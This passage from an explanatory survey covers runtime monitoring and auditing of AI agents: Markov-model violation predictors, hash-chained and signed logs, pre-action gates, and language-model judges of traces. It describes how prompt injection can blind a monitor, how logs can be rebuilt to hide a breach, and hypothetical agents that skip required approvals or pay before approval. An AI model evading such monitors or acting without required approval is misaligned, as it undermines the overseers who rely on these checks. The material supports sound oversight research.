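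Small errors in the estimated probabilities of an agent's actions can also cause large errors in its predicted risk. Suppose an agent has a 99.8% chance at each step of continuing to edit its draft, a 0.1% chance of sending it to the right party and a 0.1% chance of sending it to the wrong one. Half of its drafts will eventually leak. If the two sending probabilities are estimated from traces as 0.15% and 0.05%, each is off by only 0.05 percentage points, but the predicted risk is 25% instead of 50%.

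### ProbGuard: learning before deployment

Researchers were checking agents against Markov models before language-model agents existed. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016) automatically compiled an agent's program into a Markov chain or a Markov decision process, which the model checker PRISM could check at design time and during a run. Their agents followed written programs with a limited set of instructions. A language model has no such program to compile, so engineers have to learn the chain from what the agent does.

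*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor that predicts violations in two stages. Before deployment, experts write a few true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is a state, so five statements give up to 32 states. The experts rule out impossible transitions between states (a car that has crashed cannot reach its destination), and ProbGuard estimates the probabilities of the others from stored traces. During a run, it identifies the current state, computes the chance that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance is below a threshold, θ. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

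ProbGuard can stop the agent or add an alert to the agent's prompt. In one example, a household agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The chance of staying safe is 86%, below the threshold θ of 90%, so ProbGuard sends an alert containing the rule, the current state and the risky transition. The agent still chooses its next action.

The next state in a Markov chain depends only on the current one, so to model a deadline, the state must include the time left. Wang and colleagues do this with a countdown. When the car approaches a yellow light, the counter starts at 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, and the run enters a violation state if the car hasn't stopped in time. The 30-day payment deadline could be modelled the same way, with a state for each day left.

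The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks and hand-written code but has no language model, so the results are evidence about the prediction method and only indirectly about language-model agents. Wang and colleagues learned a chain from 30 traces in each of seven simulated scenarios and measured how long before a violation the monitor first raised an alarm. They also ran the monitor on safe drives to count false alarms.

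| Rule broken in the scenario | Average warning at θ = 0.3 | At θ = 0.5 | At θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Emergency stop at a red light (A) | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Emergency stop at a red light (B) | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Emergency stop at a red light (C) | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| No collision (A) | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
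| No collision (B) | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **Safe drives flagged** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

The monitor's longest warning without false alarms was 15.84 seconds. The 38.66-second warning came at a threshold where the monitor also flagged every safe drive, so it is weak evidence that the monitor can predict violations.

Three of the seven warnings at θ = 0.3 came less than a second before the violation. One came only 0.01 seconds before, while the monitor itself needed about 0.1 seconds to compute a risk. REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how far speeds and distances are from breaking a rule, warned sooner than this one in three scenarios at its strictest setting. Wang and colleagues don't give REDriver's false-alarm rate, so it is hard to say which monitor is better.

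### Where the 65.37% comes from

The household tests did use a language-model agent, GPT-4o-mini, on simulated chores. Dantas and colleagues cite the result in the abstract of their survey as a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions through runtime monitoring. That figure comes from one ProbGuard setting, which placed alerts in the prompt at θ = 0.9 and cut the unsafe rate from 40.63% to 14.07%.

The survey also gives a task completion rate of 80.4%, which compares the tasks the agent completed with a monitor to those it completed without one. With the monitor, the agent completed 47.74% of its tasks, down from 59.38%. The unmonitored rates for unsafe and completed tasks add up to 100%, so each run seems to have been counted as one or the other. If so, about 38% of the monitored runs ended safely but unfinished.

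Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut the unsafe rate by 93.60%, to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of tasks. With a more lenient stopping rule, at θ = 0.3, it completed 48.96% of tasks, about as many as with alerts, and the unsafe rate was 29.17%, roughly twice the rate with alerts. Part of the benefit of alerts may come from reminding the agent about safety. The experiment didn't test reminders without predictions, so it can't show how much the Markov chain contributed.

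ProbGuard also has a "probably approximately correct" learning guarantee. Given enough traces, the learned chain's probability of keeping the rule is within a chosen error of the true probability, with a chosen confidence. For an error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving models need 185 to 1,016 traces and the household models 530 to about 100,000. The driving figures are lower because they cover only the property the monitor checks. They could not obtain a broader guarantee for driving because the car stays in the same state on more than 99.9% of steps, so small errors grow as they did for the agent that kept editing its draft.

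The tested monitors used 30 traces per model, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is well short of these numbers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to those monitors. Even a certified model could be off by ten percentage points, equal to the entire 10% risk allowed when θ = 0.9.

ProbGuard adds a modest delay at runtime. Computing a risk from scratch took 430 milliseconds per decision for the household agent, but ProbGuard can compute the risk for every state in advance and look it up, which took 5 to 8 milliseconds for small models and under 50 for 32 states. The survey lists this overhead as not reported. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for early warnings "Very Low", the lowest of their four grades, because it comes from one study in two narrow domains. That rating seems fair, given the 30 traces and the sub-second warnings.

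### AgentGuard: learning during the run

While the agent runs, ProbGuard's chain stays fixed, but *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) keeps updating an MDP. A developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file and adds a logging call to each tool. A background process counts the transitions, and Storm periodically checks the updated model against the chosen properties. A dashboard shows the results, and crossing a threshold can trigger an alert or an automatic response.

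Koohestani applied it to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. In the illustrative example, after forming a new hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. A supervisor can ask for the highest probability of a successful fix, or for the lowest expected number of cycles until the agent finishes. If that number is very high, the agent may be stuck in a loop, and the deployer could end the run to save money.

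These best-case figures assume that the agent always picks the most promising action. An agent could therefore have a high estimated chance of success and still waste hours. To assess the risk of a customer data leak, the manufacturer would want worst-case figures instead. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no test of whether it prevents violations. AgentGuard also starts with no data, so its estimates are least reliable when the agent is new.

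### What the states leave out

Both systems depend on people choosing the right states. Suppose 60 of the 300 drafts had an address outside the company, and all 30 misdirected emails were among them. The risk is then 50% for outside addresses and close to zero for the rest, but a single "drafted" state assigns 10% to both. Adding the address to the state would cut the alarms from 300 to 60 without missing a leak. However, every added yes-or-no statement can double the number of states, and each state needs its own observations, so an engineer with a few hundred traces can't add many.

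Wang and colleagues concede that a coarse set of states can bias the estimates, and that their guarantee doesn't cover this error. More data wouldn't fix it. The manufacturer could record a million drafts and get a very precise estimate of 10% that was still wrong for every draft.

Some facts are not in the trace, such as whether hidden text in an invoice has changed what the agent is trying to do. A hidden Markov model treats the true state as unseen and estimates it from observations that are probabilistically related to it. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) use such a model but replace each transition probability with an interval and report the highest risk consistent with all the intervals. They prove that if the true probabilities lie within these intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor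 with the same observations.

This safety margin causes extra alarms. If the chance of a draft is between 25% and 35%, and the chance of misdirecting it is between 5% and 15%, the highest risk at "data read" is 0.35 × 0.15, or 5.25%. With a 5% threshold, the monitor would raise the alarm every time the agent opened a customer's file. Skurka and colleagues designed the method for vehicles and aircraft, where engineers can learn from simulations that record the true state. Engineers can't get a language model's intentions from a simulator in the same way, so applying the method to language models would take more than new data.

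The labelling function may also be wrong. If one detector misses 5% of personal data, another misses 5% of wrong recipients, and a leak gets through only when both fail, multiplying the two rates gives a 0.25% chance of missing a leak. That assumes the errors are independent. If both detectors fail on the same awkwardly worded emails, the chance could be as high as 5%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper bound on this chance that holds whatever the correlation. On benchmarks for agents that use a command line or call tools, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones. Computing the bound still requires knowing each detector's error rate.

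### When the agent changes

A learned chain, like a test result from before release, can go out of date when the developer updates the model or the bank changes its payment interface. Engineers call this behavioural drift. Koohestani points to learning algorithms designed for changing environments, but doesn't measure how well AgentGuard works in them.

Continuous learning is a limited remedy because a long record makes the running average slow to reflect a change. Suppose the manufacturer has collected 18,400 drafts with a 10% error rate, and an update raises the rate to 30%. After another 1,000 drafts, the running average is still only 11%. The monitor could keep just the latest 1,000 drafts, which would show the change clearly but increase Hoeffding's margin of error to about 4.3 percentage points. A deployer who knows when an update happened should start a new count that day, but this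 doesn't help when the supplier changes the model without notice.

Ferrando suggests falling back on ordinary exact monitoring whenever predictions become unreliable, which seems the right default. The $10,000 approval rule works as well right after an update as before it, provided the labels are still right. Ferrando also points to conformal prediction, which sets a margin of error from the size of a predictor's past mistakes. The basic version assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, so a deployer worried about drift needs one of the variants built for shifting data.

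Outsiders need to know which version of the agent a risk figure describes. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most monitoring papers offer local safeguards without connecting them to requirements or to evidence an auditor could use. Markov chains are convenient for auditors because a table of states and counts can fit on one page and contains no customer emails. An assessor could recompute the risks from that table but would still need a sample of traces to check the counts.

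### Unusual conduct and wrongful conduct

A model of past behaviour can also flag whatever the agent rarely does, without anyone having to write a specification, but rarity is a poor guide to wrongdoing. The first invoice from a new supplier is unusual but legitimate. If the agent has skipped the manager's approval in 40% of past runs, skipping it again is not unusual, even though it is forbidden.

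ProbGuard avoids this problem by having experts define the unsafe states, so its chain estimates the chance that the agent will break a rule rather than how unusual the run looks. An attack can still defeat it. If the traces contain no prompt injections, the chain has no data on what the agent does after one, and its risk estimate may be low even while the agent follows an attacker's instructions. Another way to look ahead is to sample several of the agent's possible next outputs, which doesn't depend on old traces.

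A high predicted risk also doesn't prove a violation. When the monitor holds a draft with a predicted risk of 10%, that estimate is based on what happened to other drafts, and this one probably has the right address. The finance manager has good reason to check it, but to record a breach, a regulator would need to show that the agent sent the email to the wrong party or that the draft itself broke an exact rule.

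## Working prototypes: records that outsiders can check

To prove that an agent broke a rule, a regulator needs a record of what the agent did, and that record usually comes from the company under investigation. The monitors in the last two sections assume that the trace is complete and accurate. An outsider can't assume this about the purchasing agent's trace, because the manufacturer may have lost entries, edited them or never made them. Researchers have built several prototypes that make such records easier to check, though each still requires the outsider to trust somebody.

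### Five things an outsider needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works back from the verdict an auditor wants to reach to the evidence it requires. It names five dimensions of auditability and argues that a record must satisfy all five to support a sound verdict.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the purchasing agent's log might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a call to the bank but omits the amount and the account |
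| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits that a policy check blocked a first payment and the agent tried again with a smaller one |
| Policy checkability | Did the action keep the rules? | It omits which invoice the manager approved |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that called the bank but not the agent that told it to pay |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A database administrator can edit it without leaving a sign |

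Nian and colleagues measure both how many actions a log records and how many of the needed facts it gives about them, because an entry can exist and still be useless. Suppose an auditor needs the time, payee, amount and account of each payment. A log that lists all 50 payments in a quarter but gives only their times covers 100% of the actions and 25% of the facts. Gaps in the lifecycle are harder to measure, because if the log has no approval entry, the manager may never have approved the payment, or nobody may have recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem. They also let each deployer decide what scores are good enough, so two firms could both call their agents auditable by very different standards.

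Their evidence that current agents fall short is indirect, because they used security flaws as a stand-in for poor records. They ran a code scanner on six well-known open-source agent projects and got 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. That count may be inflated. On another project, OpenClaw, a later version of the scanner produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 of them as probable false alarms.

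### How one missing field defeats a rule

Let *F* be the set of fields a rule needs, *S* the steps whose records could help to decide it, and *R*(*s*) the fields that survive in the record of step *s*. Nian and colleagues call the rule decidable only if

*F* ⊆ ⋃ *R*(*s*), taken over all *s* in *S*.

Therefore, if a single field in *F* is missing from every step in *S*, the auditor can answer neither "comply" nor "violate". They concede this isn't a deep result, but it has practical consequences for anyone designing a log.

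To check the approval rule, an auditor needs the amount and time of each payment, the time of each approval, and the invoice that each payment or approval belongs to. Suppose the log omits the invoice number from approvals. In one quarter the agent makes 40 payments above $10,000, and the manager sends 40 replies such as "Fine, go ahead." The auditor can't tell whether the manager approved every payment or answered twice about one invoice and never about another, and more log entries of the same kind wouldn't help. Without the invoice number, the auditor also can't check any other rule that links an approval to an invoice, such as "no approval older than seven days" or "nobody approves an invoice from a relative's firm".

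If nobody recorded a field, an auditor gains nothing by waiting for it. The monitor's "not yet decided" is different because the monitor may reach a verdict when the next event arrives.

A sensible auditor would be less strict than this definition. If the log contained only 38 approvals for the 40 payments, and each approval covered one invoice, counting alone would prove at least two breaches. The rule would still be undecidable under the definition, because a listed field is missing.

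Companies usually make broad claims, such as "a person approves every large payment". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy version, the actions and dates covered, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. One proven breach then contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every payment and that each payment complied. If a firm's logs are patchy, a breach may therefore go unproven, but the auditor still can't support the claim.

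### A hash chain over four events

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it. Real systems often use a function called SHA-256, which is too laborious to work by hand. The toy version here multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0, and the events come from the run in which the agent paid before the manager had answered.

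| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Invoice 318 arrives | 7 × 0 + 318 = 318 | 318 |
| 2. The agent asks for approval in message 52 | 7 × 318 + 52 = 2,278 | 278 |
| 3. The agent pays $12,400 | 7 × 278 + 12,400 = 14,346 | 346 |
| 4. The manager approves in message 57 | 7 × 346 + 57 = 2,479 | 479 |

Suppose an employee wants to hide the breach and changes the payment to $9,900, which needs no approval. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 846 for entry 3, but the log has 346. If the employee also changes the stored fingerprint to 846, entry 4's fingerprint is wrong, because it should now be 979. The employee would have to correct every later fingerprint in the log as well.

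The toy rule is easy to cheat because a payment of $9,400 also gives 346. SHA-256 covers the whole entry rather than one number in it, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Even a perfect hash function can't reveal an event that never entered the log. If the payment is missing from the start, the manager's approval follows entry 2, and its fingerprint is 003, from 7 × 278 + 57 = 2,003. The chain 318, 278, 003 passes every check, and the log describes an agent that asked for approval, got it and hasn't paid yet. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a prototype that adds hash chains and outside anchoring to agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

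The chain also doesn't stop someone who can recalculate all of it. Suppose an employee changes the payment to $9,900 and recalculates every later fingerprint, getting 318, 278, 846 and 979. An auditor who sees only this version will find nothing wrong.

### Whom the outsider still has to trust

A digital signature makes the chain harder to rebuild. The recording software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The employee would also need the private key to rebuild the chain. But if the manufacturer holds that key, it can still rebuild and re-sign the log.

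Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest on their four-level scale of integrity, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected ones, because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. That ranking suits a deployer worried about hackers or a faulty agent, but it is too generous for a supplier in a dispute with the manufacturer, because the supplier has to trust whoever controls the key. Nian and colleagues do point out another weakness, which is that records can be changed before they are signed. A signature added in June is no evidence that nobody edited the record in May.

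The manufacturer could give up some of this power by sending its latest fingerprint to an assessor every evening. If the assessor received 479 on Monday, the manufacturer can't produce a log on Tuesday whose fourth fingerprint is 979. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), such an outside copy can establish existence and integrity, meaning that the record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since. The copy doesn't show that the record is true or complete, and the manufacturer can still rewrite Monday's entries until it sends Monday's fingerprint.

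The outsider also has to trust whoever keeps the copies. A dishonest keeper could show one history to the supplier and another to the regulator. *NovaFabric* (2026) defends against this with independent witnesses, who jointly sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it, and with a timestamp from a trusted service. The outsider must then trust the witnesses not to collude.

Hardware attestation helps outsiders check whether the recording software is the program the manufacturer describes. A protected part of the computer measures the running program and signs the result. Outsiders still have to trust the hardware maker and whoever decides which measurement belongs to an honest program.

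Even an accurate recorder misses events that don't reach it. *HANSARD* (2026), a reference architecture for investigating groups of agents, puts recorders with hardware-protected keys at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries, so an auditor who finds entries 41 and 43 can tell that 42 is missing. This works only on channels that have a recorder. If the purchasing agent reaches the bank another way, no entry is numbered and the auditor sees no gap.

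The most direct remedy for missing entries is a second record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao works through a teaching example, with invented records, in which a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent keeps one log, the server that grants permissions keeps another, and the mail gateway keeps a third.

For the first email, all three agree. The server logged a person's approval for that recipient and that file at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same file four seconds later. The only confirmation for a second email is in the agent's chat window. The server's log has no approval for it, which contradicts the firm's claim if the log is complete. The auditor can't reach a verdict on a third email because the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage.

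All three records in this example come from departments of one firm. Having different departments write them protects the firm against a faulty agent, but gives outsiders much less protection against a dishonest firm. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a design called Sello that moves the second record outside the firm. The service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log with independent witnesses. If the bank were the receiving service, its receipts would show a payment that was missing from the agent's log. However, the supplier couldn't read those receipts without the manufacturer's help, and everyone would depend on the bank to issue them. Figuera analyses the protocol's security and times its cryptographic steps, but has not yet tested it with a real bank or a real dispute.

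### Checking and recording an action before it happens

Some prototypes combine the record with a gate, a program that checks every tool call before it leaves.

Nian and colleagues report on one such gate, Aegis, which members of the same group built. When the model issues a tool call, Aegis extracts all the text from it, looks for signs of risk and applies the deployer's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In every case, Aegis records the tool, the full request, the time, the decision and any output from the tool, and protects the entries with a hash chain and signatures.

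Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks. In the tests, it blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had selected and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to answer, so a user wouldn't notice the delay. These times cover only the automatic check, and a held payment also has to wait for the finance manager to look at it.

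A perfect score on 48 attacks is limited evidence that the gate is reliable. Even if the 48 were a random sample of all attacks, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching all 48. The sample wasn't random, and a real attacker could study the gate and try again. At the tested rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would also have to deal with about 120 false alarms. Aegis records the agent that made the call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

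Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, go further and ask when a record could count as proof that a run stayed within its authority. Their system divides the work among separate components:

1. A contract sets out whom the agent acts for, what it may do and for how long.
2. The planner, which contains the language model, proposes an action.
3. A gateway allows or denies the action and signs its decision.
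4. If the gateway allows it, a component called the effector prepares to carry it out. Only the effector has the passwords needed to change anything.
5. A recorder seals an entry before the effector acts.

A validator then makes five checks on the finished trace. The run must start from a valid contract. A gateway decision must cover every action, and no effect may follow a denial. The hashes and signatures must be intact, and the stored inputs must match those listed in the record, so that an auditor can replay the run. If the trace passes every check, the gateway issues a signed certificate.

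Rhodes and Kang prove a bound on the chance that an attacker gets a certificate for a run that broke one of the guarantees:

P(false certificate) ≤ *c* + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

Here *c* is the chance of breaking the cryptography, which is negligible for good signatures and hashes. The other terms are the chances of an action that escaped the record (ε₁), an input that nobody declared (ε₂) and a clock that ran backwards (ε₃). Cryptography can't reduce these three. If a clerk at the manufacturer has the bank password, for example, the clerk can make a payment that never enters the trace, and ε₁ may be large. The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder. That assumption is reasonable for a manufacturer that distrusts its agent, but a supplier that distrusts the manufacturer would want someone else to run both.

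On a single machine, the prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. This increased the running time by 65.9% for one very short task and by 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel ones. The short task took only 4.1 milliseconds without the prototype, far less than a call to a language model, so the larger percentage is a poor guide to the overhead for real agents. A typical trace of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression, excluding the documents and web pages an auditor would need to replay it.

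The validator rejected every trace in 10,000 trials of each attack type. The attacks included actions that bypassed the gateway and entries that the researchers altered, reordered or deleted. It accepted every intact trace. Rhodes and Kang say these results show that the mechanism works but not that it is secure, because each injected fault broke something the validator was built to check. A certificate also doesn't mean that the action was wise. If the contract lets the agent pay any invoice under $10,000, a forged invoice for $9,000 can receive a valid certificate.

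An auditor also has to know which rules applied when the agent acted. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) propose receipts that identify the exact version of each policy behind a decision. The agent signs the receipt, then the enforcement service countersigns it. An outsider could then repeat the decision under the old rules, even if the manufacturer had since raised its limit to $20,000. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for the system but have not yet published results.

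### Audit agents that read receipts

A gate can enforce rules like the $10,000 limit, but it can't easily detect whether an agent is drifting from its task. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) gives that job to smaller "audit agents". Each tool call produces a signed receipt with the name of the tool, the time, and hashes of the request and the result. The audit agents compare the receipts with a written statement of the agent's purpose, using fixed rules, a classifier trained on good and bad conduct, and a language check for contradictions. If the combined score falls too low, the system can prompt the agent to justify itself, cut off its tools or pause it.

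If a receipt holds only hashes, an auditor can use it to confirm that a request the manufacturer hands over is the original one. But the auditor can't read the amount or the payee from the hash, and so can't tell from the receipts alone whether the approval rule was followed. The agent's signature on its justification proves that the agent gave that explanation, but the explanation may still be false.

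Gupta tested the design over 150 episodes, with fairly small language models that could search, run code and edit files. On average it detected bad conduct after 11.9 seconds, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler log monitor. Even within 11.9 seconds, a payment would probably have gone through. The receipts include the result of each call, so the audit agents normally see an action only after it has happened, unless the written statement requires a challenge before costly actions.

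The paper's figures are inconsistent. The text reports a 12.4% cut in detection time, but the averages in the results table imply a cut of about 45%. The text also says that fixing a problem takes about six seconds and that false alarms are below 7%, while the table lists 9.2 seconds and 9%. The experiment suggests that audit agents can work from signed receipts with modest overhead, but its exact figures aren't reliable enough to use until someone repeats it.

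### When the log is gone

Sometimes an auditor has only the finished text, for example when four agents write a report together and an employee pastes it into an email without any record of who wrote what. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to identify which agent wrote each passage.

Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it chooses. Readers don't notice the change, but an auditor with a register of the keys can detect it. The auditor slides a window along the text, scores how well the text at each position fits each agent's key, and marks where the best match changes.

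In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. But when the researchers removed all names from transcripts of failed tasks, it identified the agent responsible for the failure in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases. Other methods were right in 0% to 4.2% of cases. Although the method is more accurate than these, an auditor who relied on it to assign blame would still be wrong about three times out of four.

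The method also needs every agent to cooperate while it writes, and an auditor everyone trusts with the keys. The tests covered accidental damage, such as missing names and scrambled boundaries, but not an attacker trying to erase the signal. The method would be of little use for the purchasing agent. It might show which agent drafted a letter to the supplier, but it can't recover a missing payment or approval.

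### Joining the records of several companies

A purchase involves at least a manufacturer, a supplier and a bank, and soon each may have its own agents. An auditor would then have to combine logs from different companies in different formats. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft posted with the IETF, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a common plan for linking these logs. In one of their examples, a person asks an agent for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. The person's agent, the booking agency's agent or the airline's agent could be at fault, and without linked records the person can't find out which.

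The draft gives each participant a role. Users, agents and outside services each record their own part. An auditing service, separate from all of them, collects and signs the records, and may add hardware attestation or enter them in a public append-only log. The auditor reads the result and doesn't have to trust the agent. There are four kinds of record:

- Interaction records hold conversations, including instructions, approvals and refusals.
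- Action records hold what happened at the point where a tool or service carried out a request.
- Delegation records hold who passed which powers to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorization transition records hold changes in permission, such as a new approval or an expiry.

A shared identifier links the records. For invoice 318, an auditor could follow it from the manager's "Fine, go ahead" to the change in the agent's permissions and then to the bank's record of the payment. The draft covers only checks after the event. Using the records to stop an agent during a run is out of scope.

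The current version, 01, is dated 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. It replaces *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, which the same two engineers posted in May. It is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a working group to produce shared record formats and a standard way to pass the identifiers between companies. On 6 July 2026, the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session to launch the group. A company that adopts the draft now is therefore relying on a document that may change or lapse.

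The prototypes are good evidence that checkable records are technically feasible. Gates and signatures add milliseconds to agent processing that already takes seconds. It is still unknown whether the records would hold up between companies with opposing interests. Rhodes and Kang used one machine. Nian and colleagues relied on open-source projects and their own group's tools, and they say they have not done a complete audit of any deployed system. They list as an open problem how several parties, each with part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole trace.

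Rival firms also have commercial reasons not to share records. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the shared identifiers can reveal the size of a company's workflow and who took part in it. A supplier could learn from them that the manufacturer was asking three competitors for quotes. The draft suggests hiding the earlier participants behind an opaque code at the company's boundary. This protects the manufacturer, but an auditor would then depend on the manufacturer to decode the chain.

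The architecture also cannot make a company record evidence against itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that it does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who collude across all the roles. If the manufacturer's agent and the supplier's agent disagree about an agreed price, and the supplier has kept no record of the conversation, the auditor has only the manufacturer's log. Record-keeping laws and penalties for destroying evidence might change what the supplier keeps, but none of these prototypes tested that.

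## Controlled experiments: catching and preventing violations

A trustworthy record is useful only if somebody can find the violations in it. The easiest way to find them is to give the trace to a language model and ask which rules the agent broke. This requires no temporal logic, and the same model can judge invoices, emails and code. In a study presented at the FAccT conference in June 2026, Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with their own monitor, TRAC, in which a language model only labels events and progression determines the verdict.

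### Language models as judges of a trace

The experiments used three simulated environments. In Trucks, the agent delivers 20 packages with one truck, under rules such as "package 3 before package 2". In TextWorld, it cooks a meal and may pick up a knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. In ScienceWorld, it uses a thermometer, and if it opens a door, it must go through at the next step. Several language models served as the agent, and every auditing method was applied to the same logs, over 40 runs.

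The simplest judge received a log and the rules in English. Others also received examples of compliance and violation, and some of those judges were given a correct list of the facts at every step too. With TRAC, the language model decided only whether each fact was true, and the monitor restarted after every final verdict.

The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported violations that are real) with recall (the share of real violations that the auditor reports):

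F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a log contains 16 violations and an auditor reports ten, eight of them real, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62.

TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even with a small labelling model, it did better than the largest models working alone as judges. Alamdari and colleagues publish the F1 scores only as a chart, so the exact margins are unclear. Giving the judges the list of correct facts didn't reliably help them, which suggests they struggled more with order and timing than with recognising events.

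This comparison favours TRAC, because the "true" violations came from TRAC's monitor running with perfect labels. F1 therefore measures agreement with TRAC's logic, and TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors. A judge lost points whenever it read an English rule differently from the formula, even if sensibly, and would also lose points for reporting the right violation one step early.

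The models labelled 98% to 99% of facts correctly in ScienceWorld and 87% to 99% in TextWorld, but only 77% to 79% in Trucks, where larger models did no better than small ones. With about one label in five wrong, the soundness theorem guarantees nothing in Trucks, though TRAC still beat the judges.

### A thousand steps between two events

To test reasoning about time by itself, Alamdari and colleagues generated traces of unrelated events, each with an animal, a shape, a colour and a number. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simple rule required one event and, at some later step, another. The complex rule was a branching tree of 16 permitted sequences.

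| What the researchers varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the two events, from 1 to 1,000 | Small models got worse from a gap of about 10 and fell to near chance; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models also got worse, and small ones were near chance |
| Rules to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | Small models got notably worse | The strongest models also got worse |
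| Facts described at each step | Small models got worse; the strongest held up | The strongest models also got worse |

Stating the rule more precisely or adding its LTL formula didn't reliably help. The small models' results should worry a deployer who wants a cheap judge, because a purchasing agent could easily log a thousand events between an invoice and its payment.

The judges had to answer from the text alone, without tools. A model that could run code might write a short script to search the thousand steps, which would amount to building a monitor. Alamdari and colleagues leave that for future work. Their results are good evidence against asking a model to judge a long log by reading it, but they provide little evidence about a model that can program.

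The judges in the log test, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also date from 2025. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on newer ones. It tested agents on τ²-bench, where they serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop under a written company policy. One of the comparison systems, NeMo Guardrails, asks a language model to judge each action before it runs. With Claude Opus 4.6, 82% of airline tasks had no violation, with or without the judge. With GPT-5.4-mini, the share rose from 64% to 76%. In the other six combinations of model and business, the judge changed it by less than five percentage points. These models ran at low reasoning effort, so a more careful judge might do better. Judging one proposed action is also a different task from auditing a finished log.

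### Four rules from data protection law

Rules about trucks and knives are convenient to test, but regulators enforce laws. In June 2026, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, described a monitor for four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The monitor, C-Trace, sits between the agent and its tools and checks that:

- the person has consented before the agent uses their data for a purpose that needs consent, such as marketing;
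- the company has declared the purpose;
- each tool call includes only the kinds of data that its purpose requires;
- the agent discloses nothing about a person who has asked for erasure.

Consent and erasure depend on what happened earlier, so a filter that reads one message at a time can't check them. Suppose a customer writes, "I already consented to marketing yesterday, just sign me up." C-Trace still blocks the marketing email, because only the company's own opt-in system can record consent.

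Kahani and colleagues tested four agents, for shopping, air travel, medical records and opening bank accounts. Each faced 400 dialogues designed to provoke a violation. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, set up not to refuse requests, so that the test measured the monitor and not the model's own refusals. Without a monitor, some kinds of attack succeeded every time. Microsoft's Presidio, which detects personal data in single messages, still let through nearly all the consent violations. C-Trace let through no violations of any kind and blocked none of the harmless dialogues.

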